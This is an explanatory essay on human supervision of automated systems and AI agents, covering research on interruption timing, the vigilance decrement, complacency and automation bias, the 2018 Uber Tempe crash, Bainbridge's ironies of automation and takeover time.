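With immediate interruption, each matching task appeared as soon as it was due. With negotiation, a blank matching task flashed for 0.15 seconds, and the player could then press keys to bring up the waiting tasks or put them away. With mediation, the software counted the diplomats on the screen and held the matching tasks back when there were many, but it let only about six build up. With scheduling, the game switched to the matching tasks every 25 seconds. Everyone practised for about an hour before the scored rounds.

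| Aim | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Finishing matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Scheduled and negotiated |
| Leaving few matching tasks undone | Immediate and mediated | Scheduled and negotiated |
| Matching correctly | Any but immediate | Immediate |
| Pressing few wrong keys | Negotiated and scheduled | Immediate |

One player, for example, saved 80 of 118 diplomats over two rounds without interruptions, compared with 65 with negotiation, 46 with immediate interruption, 46 with mediation and 39 on the schedule. Of the four ways of interrupting, negotiation also came first and the schedule last across the whole group, with no reliable difference between immediate interruption and mediation.

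McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best method overall, but that immediate interruption is best where small differences in response time are critical. This conclusion gives a lot of weight to performance in the game. Players who could negotiate did the matching tasks later, and left more of them undone, than players who had to respond at once. If those tasks stand for a machine's questions, the delays and omissions may be acceptable when the question concerns two customer records, but they would not be if a pump were about to run out of a drug.

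The experiment is also a limited test of mediation and scheduling. The mediator tracked only the number of diplomats on the screen. Under the schedule, about seven matching tasks built up between switches, and players probably lost many diplomats because they had to finish all the tasks before they could see the game again. A mediator with more information might do better. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports that computer-mediated coordination significantly shortened resumption times in initial tests.

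People also differed in which method suited them. Seventeen of the 36 preferred negotiation, but five ranked it last. On several measures, including the number of diplomats saved, people tended to do best with the method they preferred, so McFarlane suggests letting users choose. He also noticed that some players seemed to keep track of the falling diplomats while the game was hidden, and did matching tasks one at a time in the gaps. Others waited for a quiet moment and then cleared the whole queue, unaware of who had started to fall while they did so. He did not test this difference statistically.

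### What it costs to choose the moment

In *Interruption Cost Evaluation by Cognitive Workload and Task Performance*, Lee, Chung and Kim (2018) later measured how hard people worked under three of the methods, leaving out mediation. They gave participants maths problems or sentences to copy and interrupted them with more problems or sentences. They recorded pupil size, which increases with mental effort, and asked participants to rate their workload on a questionnaire developed by NASA.

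When one maths problem interrupted another, average pupil diameter was 4.6 millimetres with immediate interruption, 4.2 with scheduled and 3.5 with negotiated, and the workload ratings were 67, 35 and 29 respectively. In the other three combinations of tasks, pupils were also smallest and workload ratings lowest with negotiated interruption, which had the lowest error index as well. But negotiated interruption had the highest completion-time index in all four combinations. For maths interrupted by maths, that index was 184 with negotiated interruption, 167 with immediate and 136 with scheduled.

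Lee and colleagues conclude that negotiation is the least disruptive method, which is true if effort and errors matter more than time. Scheduled interruptions worked much better in their study than in McFarlane's game, probably because a half-finished maths problem stays as it is while the person is away, whereas the diplomats in the game keep falling.

Deciding when to switch tasks may take time. Katidioti, Borst and Taatgen (2014), in *What Happens When We Switch Tasks*, found that people's pupils widened several seconds before they interrupted themselves, and attributed this to the decision to switch. People were also slower when they chose the moment than when an outside event interrupted them. In a 1995 telephone experiment that McFarlane and Latorella describe, a second caller's name either played automatically, interrupting the conversation for about a second, or played when the user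 pressed a button. Participants preferred the automatic version by three to one and said the button disrupted their conversation more.

These results suggest that negotiation is worth offering when the interruption takes much longer than the decision about it. If the agent's question takes one second to answer, showing it may be simpler than asking whether the user wants to see it.

### Warnings

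A warning before an interruption lets people prepare to resume their work, but they often have to stop working while it lasts. In *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones had 19 students rearrange coloured discs on pegs and interrupted them with short logic problems. Without a warning, students took an average of 6.1 seconds to make their next move after an interruption. When the display froze for three seconds as a warning, they took 3.8 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds without an interruption.

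The three-second pause therefore shortened resumption by 2.3 seconds, which was less than the pause itself. Students also solved the logic problems faster after a pause, so they may still have saved time overall. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that software should let people keep typing after an alert appears, so that they can finish a thought or memorize their place without losing working time.

Letting people choose the moment did not have the same benefit. In a second experiment, 27 students could click a button to start the logic problem whenever they liked within a disc puzzle, but they resumed the puzzle no faster than after an immediate interruption. In 49% of cases they switched at once, after about a second and a half, and in 32% they put it off until the last possible move. Hodgetts and Jones think deciding when to press the button may have taken up attention the students could have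 used to prepare. A system that gives people control over timing may therefore still need to help them remember where they were.

Shorter warnings can work too. In *The Effect of Alert Type to an Interruption on Primary Task Resumption*, Andrews, Ratwani and Trafton had 44 students fill in orders for ships and interrupted them with fifteen seconds of simple addition. Three groups got a 1.5-second alert (a tone, a flashing screen or a cartoon face), and a fourth got none. Only the students who got no alert took reliably longer to resume than they normally took between actions.

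An eye tracker showed that the face drew people's eyes away from the parts of the screen they would need later. They still resumed as fast as the other groups with alerts. Andrews and colleagues suggest that a single glance at the right place is enough to link a goal to a cue. But each group had only about eleven people, too few to rule out a small remaining delay. The researchers also acknowledge that their interruption was short and easy.

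People also have to use the warning for it to help. McFarlane and Latorella describe two NASA experiments from 1991 in which warnings did not reliably help until the researchers told participants they would have to recall the interrupted task. A supervisor who expects to lose her place has a similar reason to prepare.

### Breakpoints

A *breakpoint* is a natural boundary between two parts of a task, such as the end of a paragraph or the moment after sending an e-mail. Interrupting there makes sense under the memory-for-goals theory because the person has just achieved one goal and has not yet begun the next, so she has less unfinished work to remember. In Latorella's flight simulator, pilots took longer to start an interrupting task when it arrived during a procedure than when it arrived between procedures.

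In *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks*, Brian Bailey and Shamsi Iqbal of the University of Illinois tested whether people have attention to spare at the boundaries between parts of a task. They continuously measured people's pupil size, an indicator of mental workload, during computer tasks and matched the measurements to the steps of each task. Workload fell briefly at the boundaries and tended to fall further after larger parts of a task. When someone is writing, the end of a section should therefore be a better time to interrupt than the end of a sentence.

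Timing also changes how people feel about an interruption. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Piotr Adamczyk and Bailey used models of people's tasks to predict good and bad moments to interrupt them, then interrupted them at both. The timing affected people's emotional state and how favourably they judged the system. Iqbal and Bailey later built software that detected breakpoints and held notifications until the next one. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (2008), they reported that people were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications came immediately.

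The software's models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse at distinguishing major ones from minor ones. Some work has few outward signs of its structure. If the woman writing the report stops typing, she may have finished a section or be working out its hardest sentence.

### Weighing the interruption against the delay

A breakpoint is useful only if the message can wait for it. In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research treated this as a problem in decision theory and applied it to e-mail alerts. A system can't know exactly how absorbed the user is, so it assigns a probability to each possible state of attention. The expected cost of interrupting now is

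$$C_{\text{now}} = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the person is in state $i$, and $c_i$ is the cost of interrupting her in that state.

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the woman is deeply focused, in which case an interruption would cost her 60 seconds, and a 0.4 probability that she is lightly focused, in which case it would cost 10. The expected cost is $0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 10 = 40$ seconds. If she will reach a breakpoint in two minutes, and an interruption there would cost 10 seconds, waiting saves her 30 seconds. (These figures are only illustrative.)

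But waiting also has a cost, $D$, which is whatever the delay does to the machine's work or to the world. The system should interrupt now only if

$$C_{\text{now}} < C_{\text{later}} + D$$

so in this example it should interrupt if a two-minute delay would cost more than 30 seconds.

| Message | Cost of a two-minute delay | Total cost of waiting | Cost of interrupting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
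| The backup has finished | 0 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | Wait |
| The agent is idle until she answers, at a cost of 10 seconds a minute | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | Wait |
| The agent is merging the wrong customers, and each minute of it takes 45 seconds to repair | 90 seconds | 100 seconds | 40 seconds | Interrupt now |

Her attention and the breakpoint are the same in all three cases, so the cost of delay alone decides between them.

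The calculation treats the time of the breakpoint as known. Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance it comes in two minutes and a 30% chance it comes in ten. The average wait is then 4.4 minutes, and the loss from the idle agent is 44 seconds. Interrupting her at once is now better, even though her state of mind and the agent's question are the same.

Applying the rule also requires measuring the harm from interruptions and the harm from the agent's mistakes or delays in the same unit. This is fairly easy when interruptions and mistakes both take up the same woman's time. It is much harder when the delay affects a patient or a customer and the interruption affects a nurse or a clerk, because someone has to decide how much to inconvenience one person to reduce the risk to another.

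### Estimating whether someone is free

In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), James Fogarty, Scott Hudson and colleagues reported that models using simple sensors could estimate how interruptible office workers were about as well as other people could. They cautioned that they had studied a narrow group of workers.

Later researchers have tried to measure mental workload more directly. Shaposhnik, Borst and Taatgen, in *Predicting the Optimal Time for Interruption using Pupillary Data and Classification*, recorded people's pupils during a simulated air traffic control task that varied how much they had to remember. Their program used the previous twelve seconds of data to distinguish high from low workload, with 77% accuracy. *A Real-Time Interruption Management System Based on Eye-Tracking Data* describes a similar program that worked live, with 76% accuracy, and postponed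 interruptions until it predicted low workload.

Suppose a sensor is right 76% of the time, whether the woman is deeply or lightly focused. If it indicates deep focus, the probability that she is deeply focused rises from 0.6 to about 0.83, and the expected loss from interrupting her rises from 40 to 51 seconds. If it indicates light focus, the probability falls to about 0.32 and the expected loss to 26 seconds. Without the sensor, the system should interrupt at once if waiting would lose more than 30 seconds. With the sensor, that threshold rises to 41 seconds when it indicates deep focus and falls to 16 when it indicates light focus.

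The sensor therefore affects the decision only for messages whose delay would waste between 16 and 41 seconds. Whatever it indicates, the finished backup can wait and the woman should see the wrong merges immediately. Delaying the idle agent's question would waste 20 seconds. Without the sensor the question should wait, but if the sensor indicates light focus, the woman should see it now.

Laboratory accuracy may not carry over to ordinary work, partly because pupils also respond to light. *From Lab to Field* (Maleck and Gross, 2026) lists several sources of information that systems now use to choose when to interrupt, including models of the task, signs that someone is available, and live estimates of mental load. Maleck and Gross (2025) write that simple, indirect measurements may not be precise enough, but that physiological sensors create serious privacy risks if the system has to send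 the data to a central server. With a record of when each worker was concentrating, an employer might be able to do much more than time notifications.

### Assistants that offer help unasked

Language models have made it easier to build *proactive assistants*, which offer unrequested help. Most of their suggestions can wait, so by Horvitz's rule the assistants should rarely interrupt deep concentration.

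In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Kevin Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers use one assistant that responded only to requests and two that also started conversations based on activity in the code editor. The proactive assistants made the programmers more efficient but also disrupted their work. The version that showed where it was active and what part of the code it was responding to disrupted them less.

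Nadine Kuo and colleagues followed 15 professional programmers for five days in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026). The programmers engaged with about half of the suggestions that arrived at a boundary in their work, such as just after they had recorded a finished set of changes, and dismissed most of those that arrived mid-task. This fits the earlier research on breakpoints. However, engaging with a suggestion doesn't prove that it helped, and the suggestions may have differed in content as well as timing.

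A suggestion about code quality loses little if the programmer sees it ten minutes late, but the programmer needs to know immediately if an agent has started deleting the wrong files. A system that has learned to wait for a commit before interrupting would be dangerous if it applied the same policy to both.

### Holding back the message that matters

A mediator has to estimate both the person's state and the urgency of the message, and mistakes about urgency can do much more harm. In the database example, each interruption takes between 10 and 60 seconds of the woman's time, so even a perfect reading of her attention could save her at most 50 seconds per message, while the harm from delaying a message has no such limit.

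Suppose the mediator classifies a group of messages as routine and holds each one for two minutes, saving 30 seconds every time. Occasionally one is actually urgent, and the delay causes an hour of repair work. If that happens more than once in 120 messages, the repairs take more time than the mediator saves. A mediator that is right about urgency 99% of the time would therefore lose time overall.

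Urgency is also hard to estimate because the relevant information is split among the agent, the mediator and the woman. The agent has information about the two J. Silva records, but may have none about the invoices that will go out to them in five minutes. The mediator may have good information about the woman's attention, but none about the records or the invoices. She might recognise the danger immediately, but only if she sees the message. A lower threshold for urgent messages lets more of them through but also causes more false alarms, a trade-off that alarm designers also face.

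Designers can limit the damage by capping how many messages wait, or for how long. McFarlane's mediator capped the length of its queue but gave players no sign that anything was waiting. A small, silent count of held messages, with their subjects, would let the woman overrule the mediator when she recognised something urgent. McFarlane and Latorella cite earlier work by Yoshiro Miyata and Donald Norman suggesting that people can handle a brief signal more easily than the full interruption, so the count need not distract her much, though she would still have to look at it.

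## Why people watch reliable machines badly

A supervisor could avoid badly timed messages by watching the machine continuously. Watching would then be her primary task, so a fault wouldn't interrupt her, and no software would have to judge what was urgent. But she would have to notice faults herself, and people are poor at watching for things that rarely happen.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his experiments in 1948.

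Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one equal step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. Skips were rare. Nir Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives a rate of 12 in 20 minutes, or 1 per cent of movements, while PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology experiments, gives just over half a per cent.

People who watched for two hours without a break missed more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this growing failure to detect rare signals during a watch the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments, at least half of the loss usually came within 15 minutes, and the decline was complete after 20 to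 35 minutes.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. He told one group to expect more skips after an hour, when a second display would show an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but they did no better. Another group had to wait for a telephone call as they watched, which made them worse overall. When the call came after an hour, it only urged them to try harder, but their detection then rose sharply, so they had evidently still been able to see the skips.

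People can watch badly even when their performance doesn't decline over time. In experiments from the 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Detection declined little or not at all, but people missed signals throughout.

### Boredom or hard work

The older explanation for the decrement is that watching provides so little stimulation that people get bored, become less alert and let their attention drift. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue instead that the task demands too much. In their account, the watcher has to examine every event and decide whether it is a signal, which uses up mental resources that she has no chance to restore.

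People report that vigilance tasks are demanding. They are more distressed and less engaged at the end of a task than at the start, especially when it is difficult. Warm and colleagues also cite ultrasound measurements showing that blood flow in the brain changes as people detect fewer signals.

People detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even though a busier display might be expected to relieve boredom. Their detection also tends to fall more steeply over time. According to the National Academies chapter, faster events do harm even when the proportion of signals stays the same. People also do worse when events come at irregular times, because they have no safe moment to look away.

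In 2003 Grier, Warm and Dember compared a standard vigilance task with one designed to make people respond mindlessly. People pressed a button for each rare signal in the standard task, and for every event except the signals in the other. Detection fell over time in both tasks, and people found them equally demanding and stressful.

These ratings don't rule out boredom, because paying attention to something dull is hard work. Helton and Russell (2015) mention attempts to combine the two accounts. They also point out that the resource theory concerns particular mental processes, not a general store of willpower.

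Part of the decrement may need neither explanation. People who report fewer signals may see as well as before but have become less willing to say that they saw something. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false reports as well as correct ones. An observer's sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the proportion of signals she reports, $F$ is the proportion of ordinary events she wrongly reports as signals, and $z$ converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

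Suppose an observer starts by reporting 85% of skips and wrongly reporting 5% of ordinary movements, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.7. An hour later she reports only 75% of skips. If she still wrongly reports 5% of ordinary movements, $d'$ has fallen to 2.3, and she has become worse at telling the two apart. If her false reports have dropped to 2.2%, $d'$ is still 2.7. She can tell them apart as well as before, but she wants stronger evidence before she reports a skip.

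According to the National Academies chapter, many experiments have found that people adopt this stricter standard without losing sensitivity. Sensitivity falls mainly when signals are hard to make out, events come quickly, or the task puts a load on memory. The standard may become stricter because people learn how rare the signals are. Someone who has seen a hundred ordinary movements for every skip has good reason to doubt that the next odd-looking one is a skip, but her doubt will make her miss some real skips.

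### Complacency and automation bias

Mackworth's participants had to do all the watching themselves, but a person supervising an automated system often has a machine that is supposed to detect faults, so she may leave the watching to it. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice.

Suppose an AI agent wrongly merges the records of two customers called J. Silva, and the supervisor fails to correct the mistake. If she has been reading every line of the agent's log for forty minutes and misses this one, the vigilance decrement is a likely cause. If she stopped opening the log last week because the agent had been doing well, and its record wasn't good enough to justify that, she was complacent. If she saw that the addresses differed but accepted the merge because the agent had labelled it a match,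 she showed automation bias. A rest might help in the first case but not in the second, because she isn't opening the log.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They count errors of omission as automation bias. In these errors, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt her, which is hard to distinguish from complacency. They found that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

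The classic experiment is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

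The routine's reliability stayed constant for one group, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for another. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting far fewer of the routine's failures than the varying-reliability group. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

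A likely reason is that checking the system gauges takes no attention from other work when monitoring is the only task. When people also have to manage tracking and fuel, each check takes their eyes off tasks where neglect soon shows. Someone who trusts the automated routine will check it less and attend to those tasks instead. It is also possible that the failures were so easy to spot without other tasks that no difference could appear.

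Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with varying reliability, and some of the people with constant reliability had a routine that was always unreliable. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence that people monitor reliable machines worse than unreliable ones, although it is often cited as such. Varying reliability may have helped people monitor the routine by keeping them from settling on a fixed opinion of it.

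*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) compares reliability levels more directly. Ninety-six people monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well at all three levels, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly. They did worse when their workload was high, which fits the 1993 result. They also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This makes sense because people have to be looking to find a miss, whereas a false alarm draws their attention.

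The 2019 result is evidence against the simple rule that people check more reliable machines less. But each person watched all three displays at once and may have checked them all in the same way. Someone who works with a single reliable machine for months has more chance to learn that checking it rarely reveals a problem.

### When checking stops paying

Suppose it takes the supervisor ten seconds to check a merge, and a wrong merge that she doesn't catch takes 20 minutes to repair later. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth making when

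$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the merge is wrong, $L$ is the loss that catching it would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

| Merges the agent gets right | Checking time per error found | Average saving from one check | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 minute 40 seconds | 120 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 99% | 17 minutes | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 hours 47 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 10 seconds |

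A supervisor checking the least reliable agent finds an error every couple of minutes, which reminds her why she is checking. She would have to check the most reliable agent for almost three hours to find one, and she will probably give up long before that. Reliability can therefore weaken monitoring even if she never decides to trust the machine, because she checks less when checking rarely finds a failure.

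People also become complacent when no automation is involved. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance describes a near miss in Doncaster in 2015 in *Complacency*. A team of railway workers walked back along a line where trains were running, assuming it was safe because they had done the same earlier that day without incident.

At 99.9% reliability, however, the table suggests that the supervisor is right to stop checking every merge. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar objection, arguing that calling people complacent blames them for missing signals when their behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted by Aerossurance. A person with several things to watch has to divide her attention, and she is sensible to look less often at the one that seldom fails. If a fault appears and does its damage between two well-timed looks, she will miss it without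 having done anything wrong.

The proportion of failures she catches can also be misleading. If she checks a thousand merges by the 90% reliable agent and catches nine errors out of ten, about ten wrong merges get through. If she checks none of a thousand merges by the 99.9% reliable agent, she catches no errors, but on average only one wrong merge gets through.

The objection is weaker when a failure would be very harmful. If a wrong merge would cause harm equivalent to a hundred hours of work, checking the most reliable agent still takes ten seconds but saves six minutes on average. Skipping the check would then be complacent, even though the supervisor would almost never find anything.

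To show that someone was complacent, researchers need to show that she checked the machine less often than she should have, not just that she missed a failure. How often she should have checked depends on how often the machine fails, how much harm a missed failure would do and how much attention her other tasks require. Researchers can measure how often she did check by, for example, tracking her eyes. Someone may also check too little because the manufacturer misled her about the failure rate, which is a good reason not to use "complacent" as an accusation.

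*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt at such a test, using data from an earlier flight simulation experiment. According to the model, the best checking strategy in that simulation did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. This weakens the case that they were complacent, though they may still have been checking too little at the start.

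Accident investigators rarely have data of this kind. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch listed "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it reviewed, going back to 2005. Aerossurance cautions that investigators may have used complacency as a convenient label.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Uber was developing the driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

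According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported by Fortune (2018), the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the car was driving itself. The operator had to notice the danger and brake without any alert from the system. She began braking only after the car had hit Herzberg, according to Business Insider's *The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian*.

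The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for this crash, although the timing is consistent with it. The operator had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes, and in the vigilance experiments that followed Mackworth's, at least half of the decline had usually happened by then. But in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that she had failed to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Mackworth's participants, by contrast, were watching the pointer when they missed skips.

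Complacency is a better explanation, with the phone as the competing activity. The rational-sampling objection does little to excuse her, because the driving system was still experimental and a missed failure could kill someone. Only very strong evidence of reliability could have justified looking away from the road for several seconds.

Moray and Inagaki's point about design still applies. The NTSB found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, had supervised its operators ineffectively, and lacked adequate ways to address their complacency. It traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. Uber had given one person a long, uneventful watch with no backup alert, and the research since Mackworth gave good reason to expect such a person to stop watching eventually.

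### Keeping people watching

In one simulator experiment where the automation failed silently, drivers who had another task to do strayed out of their lane significantly more often than those without one. A camera that tracks a driver's gaze could detect that she is looking at her phone and warn her. But it would not have helped Mackworth's participants, who could miss a skip while looking straight at the pointer.

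Remote supervisors have similar difficulties. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) had people supervise several simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours with automated help. Accuracy on the more demanding surveillance task fell over time, especially when the automation was less reliable. Participants also came to depend less on the automation for that task, the opposite of growing complacency. Wohleber and colleagues recommend that designers consider operators' motivation and stress as well as their attention to the automation.

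Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people supervising AI agents are prone to the same failures, and that prolonged use also erodes the skills and awareness they need to step in. A user has her own goal to pursue while the agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than she can review them. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency under such competing demands. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, however, and did not measure how often people check agents of different reliability.

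One possible remedy is to give supervisors more errors to find. The National Academies chapter cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare for both groups. An employer could apply this to the database job by planting false merges among the real ones. If one merge in fifty were a planted error, the supervisor would find one after about eight minutes of checking, even with the most reliable agent. The planted errors would need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or she would learn to spot only the planted ones. The employer would also have to remove any planted errors she missed.

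## Taking over when the automation fails

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to respond to it. If an AI agent is merging the wrong customer records, she can often stop it and repair them at her own pace. But a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft immediately, with the skill and knowledge of the situation she has at that moment, and long periods of automatic flight can reduce both.

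### Bainbridge's ironies

In the five-page paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why operators of industrial plants and flight decks struggle to take over when automation fails. The paper starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to replace them by automating as much as possible. The operator keeps only the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks suit a person or fit together as a job.

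The operator's main remaining duties are to monitor the automation and to take over when it fails. People monitor badly when little happens, as Mackworth's experiments showed, so Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must do the monitoring. But then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

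Even an alert operator may be unable to judge whether a computer's decisions are right. The computer can consider more variables than she can, and faster, so she can't check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, she has little basis for overruling it.

Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, for example, the controller may let in more liquid to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the inlet valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

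An operator who takes over when the automation fails needs skills that she has stopped using. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners kept overshooting. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may perform like a beginner again. She will also find it hard to tell whether the process's odd behavior comes from the fault or from her own corrections.

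The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never get this experience.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. She is also likely to face an unusual problem that requires more skill than normal, and her skills have weakened from lack of practice. Better automation gives her even less practice, which is why Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

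Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought only an automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds.

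She reports no experiment of her own. The studies she cites on manual skill compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they don't show how much skill an individual operator loses after automation, or how quickly.

### Situation awareness

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to follow. Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied pilots and other operators, divides it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot perceives a problem when she sees that the left fuel tank is emptying faster than the right. She comprehends it when she realises that the tank is leaking, and projects it when she works out that the aircraft will run out of fuel before it lands.

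Someone can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example of confusion about the autopilot's mode. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended. A crew can read the figures correctly and still make this mistake if they misunderstand how the autopilot will use them.

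### People out of the loop

Researchers describe a person as *out of the loop* when the automation makes the decisions and she only watches. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make decisions. When the program failed and people had to decide for themselves, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

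Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from processing information actively to processing it passively. A person choosing a route has to work out what the information means, but someone watching a program choose doesn't have to.

Wickens, Onnasch and others later combined 18 studies in which people used systems with different *degrees of automation*. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one stage or takes on a later stage. For example, hospital software might draw attention to symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a drug, and finally give the drug itself.

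The researchers ranked the systems in each study by degree of automation and by the results people got with them, then calculated how closely the rankings agreed, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for complete reversal. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. People with more automation also tended to report less workload (−0.24) and to have poorer situation awareness (−0.29), but these relationships were weaker. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this trade-off to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder.

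Results vary a lot between the studies behind the averages. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment included in the analysis, awareness improved with more automation and recovery after failure hardly changed. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many seconds of delay or how many errors a failure will cause.

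The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six studies measured it, and members of the same research team ran both.

Critics also doubt that the pattern applies to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and they found little evidence in those four that the degree of automation predicted performance, workload or awareness. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they report testing licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a plant's control room. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

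Wickens and colleagues reply that the crews faced a failed valve in the plant, while the automation guiding them through procedures kept working. Crews might well handle a broken valve better with help from a working program, but this doesn't show how they would cope if the program gave them a wrong step. The awareness measure also tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than whether they knew the current values. And the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

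The objection about what failed is a good one, but it doesn't show that the trade-off exists in a real control room. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex settings is ambiguous. The trade-off is reasonably well supported for people doing laboratory tasks they have recently learned, but researchers still need to test it with experts by making the automation itself fail.

### How long a takeover takes

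*Takeover time* is the time from a request to take control until the person acts. For example, a driver may be reading a message while her car drives itself. She hears the chime to take over and looks up (noticing), sees that a lorry has stopped in her lane (understanding), chooses to change lanes (deciding) and turns the wheel (acting). If the automation fails silently, there is no request, and noticing may take longer than the other three steps together.

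Taking over from automation is harder in one way than resuming an interrupted task like writing, where the work is still as the writer left it. Traffic changes while a driver isn't looking, so remembering where she left off is of little use when she takes over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task other than driving. They were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, or if the request came as a sound or vibration and not just on a display.

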